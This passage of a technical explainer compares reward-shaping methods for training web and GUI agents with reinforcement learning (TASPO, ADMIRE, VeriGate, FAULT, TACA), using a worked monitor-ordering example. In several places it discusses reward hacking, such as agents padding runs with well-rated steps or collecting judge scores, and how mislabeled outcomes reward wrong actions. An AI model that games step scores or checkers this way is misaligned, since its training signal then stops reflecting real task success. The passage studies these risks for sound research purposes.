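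A person should also read some of the runs in which the signals conflict, because the numbers alone can't show what the agent has learned to do. Well-rated failures are the most urgent to read, since they include both errors like C's and any new trick for collecting step scores. Poorly rated successes show whether training is penalizing exploration like B's. The reviewer should choose runs at random within each group and compare them with runs from earlier checkpoints. A small sample can miss a new exploit. If none of 30 well-rated failures shows one, the true share could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence).

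## Letting the outcome limit what step scores can change

If a developer adds step scores to the outcome reward and gives them a large enough weight, training can favour run C, which sent its order to the wrong address. Several methods from 2026 reduce this risk by using the outcome label to decide whether training makes a run's actions more or less likely. They use the step scores only to set how much of that reward or penalty each action gets.

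### Weights that keep the sign of the outcome

The most direct way to do this is to multiply the outcome advantage by a positive weight at each step. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, call their version TASPO:

step advantage = outcome advantage of the run × w

1 − ε ≤ w ≤ 1 + ε, and the weights in each run average 1

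Since ε is below 1, every weight is positive, so reweighting can't make a step's advantage positive in a failed run or negative in a successful one. The weights average 1, so the run's mean advantage is the same as under GRPO.

The weights come from comparing each step with the rest of its run. If d is a step's rating minus the run's mean rating, then

q = tanh(sign of the outcome advantage × d / τ)

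w = 1 + (ε/2) × (q − mean q of the run)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a smaller τ pushes q closer to those limits. The sign is needed because a large weight increases the reward in a successful run but increases the penalty in a failed one. A well-rated step should therefore get a large weight in a successful run and a small weight in a failed run.

TASPO uses its own kind of rating, but the step scores from the monitor example can illustrate its weighting. The table uses ε = 0.5 and a τ so small that q is 1 or −1 for any step whose rating differs from the run's mean.

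| Step | Score | GRPO | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A searches, or adds the monitor to the basket | 0.8 | +1 | +0.75 |
| A opens the right item, or orders to the office | 1.0 | +1 | +1.25 |
| B's six detour steps | 0 | +1 | +0.8 |
| B's other four steps | 0.8 or 1.0 | +1 | +1.3 |
| C searches, or adds the monitor to the basket | 0.8 | −1 | −1.25 |
| C opens the right item, or orders to the home address | 1.0 | −1 | −0.75 |
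| D searches | 0.8 | −1 | −0.65 |
| D opens an unrelated page | 0 | −1 | −1.15 |

C's four steps get −1.25, −0.75, −1.25 and −0.75. Because the judge was wrong about the address, the order that made the run fail gets one of the smallest penalties, but it is still penalized. If the judge had noticed the address and scored the order 0, the order would get −1.375 and the other three steps −0.875 each. B's exploration gets a smaller advantage than its other steps, but still a positive one.

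The weights can also penalize a correct step. Under plain GRPO, A's +1 and C's −1 cancel on the three steps they share. With these weights, searching gets +0.75 from A and −1.25 from C, a net penalty of 0.5, even though it was right in both runs. This happens because τ is so small that the gap between 0.8 and 1.0 has the same effect as any other gap. With TASPO's default settings (ε = 0.4 and τ = 0.5), C's steps would get about −1.04 and −0.96, so the small difference in score would change the penalty only slightly.

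Other methods use similar weights. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), which concerns reasoning tasks, builds them from actual step scores:

w = 1 + sign of the outcome advantage × λ × (step score − run's mean) / run's standard deviation

With λ = 0.25, this gives C exactly the values in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. The method then clips the weights to a fixed range, so they may no longer average 1. *GEAR* (2026) bases its weights on how far the agent's text diverges from what a teacher model would write. Greater divergence lowers the weight in successful runs and raises it in failed ones.

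### How TASPO rates an action

TASPO scores a step by how much more likely the agent would have been to take that action if it had received advice drawn from successful runs of the same task. It doesn't use a judge to decide whether the step was good.

1. An analyser model reads the successful runs in the group and writes conditional guidance, such as requirements and the right order of actions. It has to quote an action and a page view in support of each item.
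2. For each run, the analyser keeps the guidance that applies to what happened in that run. It doesn't see the outcome label at this stage, though the recorded pages may reveal the result. The guidance must have support from a successful run other than the one it applies to.
3. A frozen copy of the agent calculates the probability of each recorded action with and without the guidance.

The rating is the mean, over the tokens that make up the action, of

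log P(token | guidance and history) − log P(token | history)

TASPO clips each token's change before averaging so that one unusual token can't dominate.

This rating might reveal C's error even though the step judge missed it. Guidance from A and B could include a reminder to confirm the office address before ordering. With that reminder, the agent should be less likely to place an order on a page that shows the home address, so that action's rating would fall and its penalty would grow.

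How B's detours are judged depends on the wording. "Check each item's returns policy" would support them, while "open the third monitor" would make them look like mistakes, even though the agent couldn't have known which monitor was right. The analyser is instructed not to turn one successful run into a mandatory plan, which should reduce this problem.

The method needs successful runs to work. If a group has only one, that run keeps weights of 1, because no other run can supply guidance for it. If every run fails, all advantages are 0, as with GRPO.

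### TASPO's results on WebShop

Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen models and tested each on 128 WebShop tasks. The table gives the success rates.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Guidance signal alone | 3.1% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| GRPO | 63.3% | 75.0% | 43.0% |
| SDAR | 68.0% | 82.8% | 58.6% |
| TASPO | 78.1% | 76.4% | 64.8% |

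TASPO clearly beat GRPO on two of the models. On the 7B model, its gain of 1.4 points amounts to fewer than two tasks and could be chance, since results for the 3B model varied by about 2.6 points between training seeds. SDAR, which also learns from guidance available only during training, beat TASPO by 6.4 points on the 7B model. SDAR keeps the guidance as a separate training objective and controls its influence, so limiting the guidance to positive weights isn't always the better choice.

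Another method, OPID, beat TASPO on the 7B model with 79.7%. The paper lists identical WebShop and question-answering results for OPID on the 7B and 1.7B models, which looks like a copying error, so the 1.7B comparison with OPID isn't usable. The paper marks the sources of its main results as "pending final-run verification".

Training on the guidance signal alone left the 3B model at 3.1% success, barely better than no training. Adding the signal to the outcome reward as a second objective raised success on ALFWorld's household tasks from 75.0% to 81.7%, so it evidently carries some useful information. Using it as weights instead gave 87.9%. But the two methods differ in the form of the signal as well as its limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving the sign.

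### Different rewards for successes and failures

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method, ADMIRE. A model reads a successful run and lists its essential steps as milestones, then revises the list when the agent finds a better route. During training, a small text-comparison model measures the similarity, r, between each action's description and the next milestone. The milestone counts as reached if r is above 0.75.

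The reward then depends on the outcome. If the task has K milestones and the run has reached k of them so far, the milestone term at each step is

successful run: r if the step reaches a milestone, otherwise 0

failed run: k/K + 0.5r if the step reaches a milestone, otherwise k/K

A successful run therefore gets no extra credit for redundant steps, while a failed run gets credit for partial progress. The step's total reward is

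total = outcome label + λ × milestone term

λ = 0.3 × 0.99^epoch

ADMIRE also subtracts 0.5 for a badly formatted action. The weight falls to about 0.11 after 100 epochs and 0.04 after 200, so the outcome gradually counts for more.

Suppose the four milestones for the monitor task are searching, opening a suitable item, adding it to the basket and placing the order, and that every match has a similarity of 1. C reaches all four, so its milestone terms are 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. A gets 1.0 at every step. C's order to the wrong address therefore has the largest milestone term of any step in the group. ADMIRE could easily miss the address, because milestones written under its instructions use placeholders for details such as names and dates.

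The outcome label keeps the totals in the right order as long as λ is small enough. A step in a successful run gets at least 1, which is what B's detours get. A step in a failed run gets at most 1.5λ. Every step of a successful run therefore ranks above every step of a failed one if

1.5λ < 1, or λ < 2/3

C's order would outrank A's only if λ were above 2, because A also gets a milestone reward. At ADMIRE's starting weight of 0.3, a failed run can total at most 0.45.

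Ranking the totals correctly doesn't guarantee that learning goes in the right direction. ADMIRE subtracts the mean of all steps in the group from each step's total and divides the result by their standard deviation. In the monitor example, C's steps get −1.16, −1.01, −0.85 and −0.70, while B's detours get +0.42 and its other steps +1.03. But in a group of eight with one run like A, one like C and six like D, the mean is so low that C's order step gets +0.53. ADMIRE can therefore give good steps in failed runs positive credit, which TASPO can't do, but it can also reward the step that caused the failure.

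*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats failures separately. It centres process scores only in runs with a wrong answer, because a judge can give high scores to a fluent but incorrect solution.

### What ADMIRE gained

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on AndroidWorld and compared ADMIRE with training on outcomes alone and training with GPT-4o's step ratings.

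| Training | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 14.3% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 9.5% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 19.0% |

ADMIRE's lead over the outcome reward is about five of the 116 tasks. The percentages for hard tasks fit a set of 21, of which the four models would have solved three, two, three and four. These counts are too small to show that ADMIRE is especially good at long tasks. The results by difficulty also imply an overall success rate of 36.2% for the outcome reward, not the 39.7% listed, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs.

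The method also worked on WebShop with a smaller model. Its success rate was 57.0%, compared with 50.0% for the outcome reward and 51.7% for the process reward. With each of two other training algorithms, it improved on the outcome reward by about six points.

Zheng and colleagues found that the success rate fell when they changed the asymmetric rule to give successful runs the k/K term as well. Removing the term from failed runs caused the largest drop of any change they tested. Partial credit in failed runs therefore seems to matter most, even though it risks rewarding near misses like C.

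ADMIRE adds little computing time. Its text-comparison model agreed with human labels on 81.3% of 500 pairs of actions and milestones and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o agreed on 85.4% and took 780 seconds. Training with ADMIRE took 12.7% longer than with the outcome reward alone, while using GPT-4o to rate steps more than doubled the training time.

### Does the weight need to decay?

Removing the gradual reduction in λ did not lower ADMIRE's success rate, and on a set of small web tasks the rate rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.0%. These results don't support the argument for reducing λ over time, which is that partial credit helps an agent that rarely succeeds but may distract one that usually does. Zheng and colleagues suggest that milestones that change with the agent stay useful throughout training.

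The starting weight mattered more. On AndroidWorld, success was highest at 0.3, stayed high up to 0.75 and declined at 0.9. Both 0.75 and 0.9 are above the 2/3 limit, but the decay brings 0.75 below it after 12 epochs and 0.9 only after 30. The limit could explain this pattern, but so could other effects of a large weight.

The decay also has no effect when all runs in a group have the same outcome, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, as it does with the additive rewards. In a group of two runs like A and two like B, each detour step gets −1.15 whether λ is 0.3 or 0.003. A developer who wants the step scores to fade has to apply the decaying weight after the division.

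*Self-Credit* (2026) lets the outcome limit what step scores can change by multiplying the outcome advantage by a weight for each turn. The penalty for repeating unsuccessful searches starts strong and weakens later so that the agent can explore more. The strong early penalty is risky for web agents, because an agent that hasn't yet learned to check item pages could learn to avoid them.

### Using step scores only when every run fails

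On hard tasks, it is common for every run in a group to fail, and GRPO and TASPO can't use these groups. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight attempts about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only in these groups. It tests this method on mathematics problems, where the outcome checker compares the final answer with a stored one.

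If a group contains both successes and failures, VeriGate uses the ordinary GRPO advantage. If every run succeeds, it does nothing. If every run fails, it first adds up the step scores from each step to the end of the run:

c = this step's score + all later step scores in the run

advantage = (c − mean of all c in the group) / standard deviation of all c in the group

The sum gives a step credit for the steps it made possible. For the four monitor runs, the rule has no effect. B keeps +1 and C keeps −1 at every step, so neither the judge's low scores for exploration nor its mistake about the address does any harm. But if the group contained two runs like C and two like D, the step scores alone would determine the advantages. The table compares the resulting advantages with ADMIRE's, assuming that ADMIRE has milestones from an earlier success.

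| Step | GRPO or TASPO | ADMIRE | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C searches | 0 | +0.12 | +1.96 |
| C opens the right item | 0 | +0.67 | +1.32 |
| C adds the monitor to the basket | 0 | +1.23 | +0.52 |
| C orders to the home address | 0 | +1.78 | −0.12 |
| D opens an unrelated page | 0 | −0.98 | −0.92 |

ADMIRE gives the wrong order the highest advantage. VeriGate's figures look much better, but partly by luck, since the order gets a negative advantage only because no scores follow it. If the agent had then opened its order history and the judge had scored that step 1.0, the order would get about +0.29. Adding up scores also favours early steps in long runs, so an agent could raise those steps' advantages by padding a run with well-rated actions.

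The next table shows how much it matters when a trainer uses the scores. It gives the mean accuracy of a 1.5B Qwen model over six sets of mathematics problems, calculated from the published results.

| Training signal | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores, in every group | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, only when every run fails | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores, in every group | 21.7% |
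| Summed step scores, only when every run fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The same scores did harm when used in every group but seemed to help when used only in groups without a success. The gain over GRPO is modest. About 70% of it comes from one of the six sets, and an improved version of GRPO that uses no step scores reached 26.6%. Agrawal and colleagues also added a weighted outcome reward to every step score in every group, but raising the outcome's weight did not consistently improve results.

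The VeriGate paper used a second step judge, which played no part in training, to look for reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the training judge but only 0.03 from the second judge. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests it had learned less behavior that only the training judge would reward.

VeriGate may not work as well for web agents, because Fan and colleagues found a weaker link between steps and outcomes in agent tasks. It relies on the step judge in groups where every attempt fails, so there is no success to correct the judge. Running more attempts is a safer way to get a signal if the agent sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, every attempt fails in about 66% of groups of eight but only about 19% of groups of 32.

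### Penalties with a ceiling

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, use step information in every group but limit its total effect. After each run, the agent reads the outcome and reports its own errors, with the type, the step and an exact quotation for each. The system discards reports whose quotations don't match the run. It then estimates a price for each type of error by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task:

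total penalty = λ × (sum of price × errors of that type per step, up to a maximum of 1)

The system divides this penalty among the steps with reported errors. For yes-or-no outcomes, it keeps the total penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure, so steps in successful runs still score higher than steps in failed ones.

B may lose nothing for opening wrong items. An error type that isn't associated with failure gets a penalty of 0, and this applies to B's visits if successful runs open wrong items as often as failed runs do. C remains a problem in groups without a success. If the agent doesn't report the wrong address, C gets no penalty and scores higher than D.

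On ALFWorld, 95% of groups gave the agent something to learn from, compared with 41% under GRPO. On WebShop, the larger of Zhu and colleagues' two models had an average task score 2.3 points higher than that of SEED, the best rival method, but SEED's rate of purchases that fully matched the request was 2.7 points higher. Zhu and colleagues think a likely reason is that they used a graded outcome, which gives credit for partial matches. Such an outcome would also give most of the credit to an order that is right except for the address.

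### What if the outcome label is wrong?

All these rules pass every false outcome label on to the agent. Suppose the checker reads only the thank-you page and wrongly labels C a success. A, B and C then each have an outcome advantage of about +0.58. With the weights from the first table, C's order gets +0.72, and no step score can make it negative.

The damage can also affect other runs. TASPO would draw guidance from C, and ADMIRE could take milestones from it. ADMIRE's instructions favour a shorter list of steps when a new run shows one, so a run that passed despite skipping a required check could look like an improvement.

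Adding the step scores to the label wouldn't solve this, because the judge gives A and C the same scores, so they would still get the same reward. It wouldn't help much with a false failure either. If the checker wrongly rejected A, adding the mean step score with a weight of 1 would raise the advantage of both A and C to +0.14. Only better evidence about the address can distinguish A from C, so a developer should recheck the labels of such runs or leave them out.

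How much a false label matters also depends on whether the errors are random. If a checker rejects a share f of successful runs and accepts a share s of failed ones, the average label is 1 − f for a success and s for a failure, which leaves a gap of

1 − f − s

As long as this gap is positive, the labels still favour success on average, and random errors mainly slow learning down. The Universal Verifier's error rates on its first test set give a gap of 0.67. Errors that depend on what the agent does are more dangerous. If a script always rejects one way of writing the office address, the agent learns to avoid that format, and more training makes the agent avoid it more consistently.

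### Good steps in failed runs

A second objection applies even when every label is right. C's search was a good action, but under TASPO it always gets a penalty. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measured what happened when a 3B Qwen model received many such penalties while learning to solve mathematics problems with a code tool. Its accuracy first rose, then fell below that of a reference model trained without tools, while a shrinking share of its tool calls ran successfully.

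The failed runs contained more tool calls, partly because the model tended to retry failed calls. The penalties on tool calls could therefore outweigh the rewards, even for calls that had worked. Giving longer runs more weight in training turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

The paper's remedy, TACA, raises the advantages of all tool calls in a group by the same amount until their mean is no longer negative. Suppose two successful runs search once each and two failed runs search three times each. GRPO gives each of the two searches in the successful runs an advantage of +1 and each of the six in the failed runs −1, so the mean is −0.5. TACA adds 0.5 to each, so searches in the successful runs get +1.5, those in the failed runs get −0.5, and the total is 0. The agent still learns to prefer what the successful runs did, but training no longer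 pushes it away from searching in general.

TACA combines the shift with two other changes, one of which replays tool calls from successful runs. Together they raised a 1.5B model's success rate on WebShop from 56.8% to 67.2%, but this doesn't show how much the shift alone contributed. A web developer could apply the same correction to searches and item visits, but should exclude final committing actions such as placing an order, because a penalty on C's order is correct.

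The alternative is to let good steps in failed runs earn positive credit, as ADMIRE does. That helps only if the step judge can distinguish C's good search from its bad order. If it can't, a small penalty on the search does less harm than a reward for sending the monitor to the wrong address.

### Choosing a rule

The table assumes that the developer has tested both the outcome checker and the step judge on a sample of the agent's own runs.

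| Outcome checker | Step judge | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Untested, or little better than guessing | Outcome labels alone | The agent learns nothing from groups with a single outcome |
| Reliable | Usually right, but misses some fatal steps | Positive weights that average 1, as in TASPO | Good steps in failed runs still get a penalty |
| Reliable, and most tasks have had at least one success | Recognizes stages of the task, but not wrong details | ADMIRE, with λ below 2/3 | Near misses like C can get positive credit when successes are rare |
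| Reliable, with a yes-or-no outcome | Can quote evidence for each error it reports | Penalties with a ceiling, as in FAULT | A missed error makes a failed run look better than other failures |
| Reliable, but most groups contain no success | Catches fatal steps in failed runs | Step scores only in those groups, as in VeriGate | Tested only on mathematics |
| Reliable, but most groups contain no success | Misses fatal steps | Outcome labels alone, with more runs per task | More computing time |
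| Reliable | Reliable, including on final committing actions | A separate step advantage added to the outcome advantage | Too large a weight can still reverse the outcome |
| Wrong at random | Any of the above | The rule for a reliable checker, with more runs per task | Slower learning |
| Wrong in a consistent way | Any of the above | No training on the affected tasks until the checker is fixed | Fewer tasks to train on |
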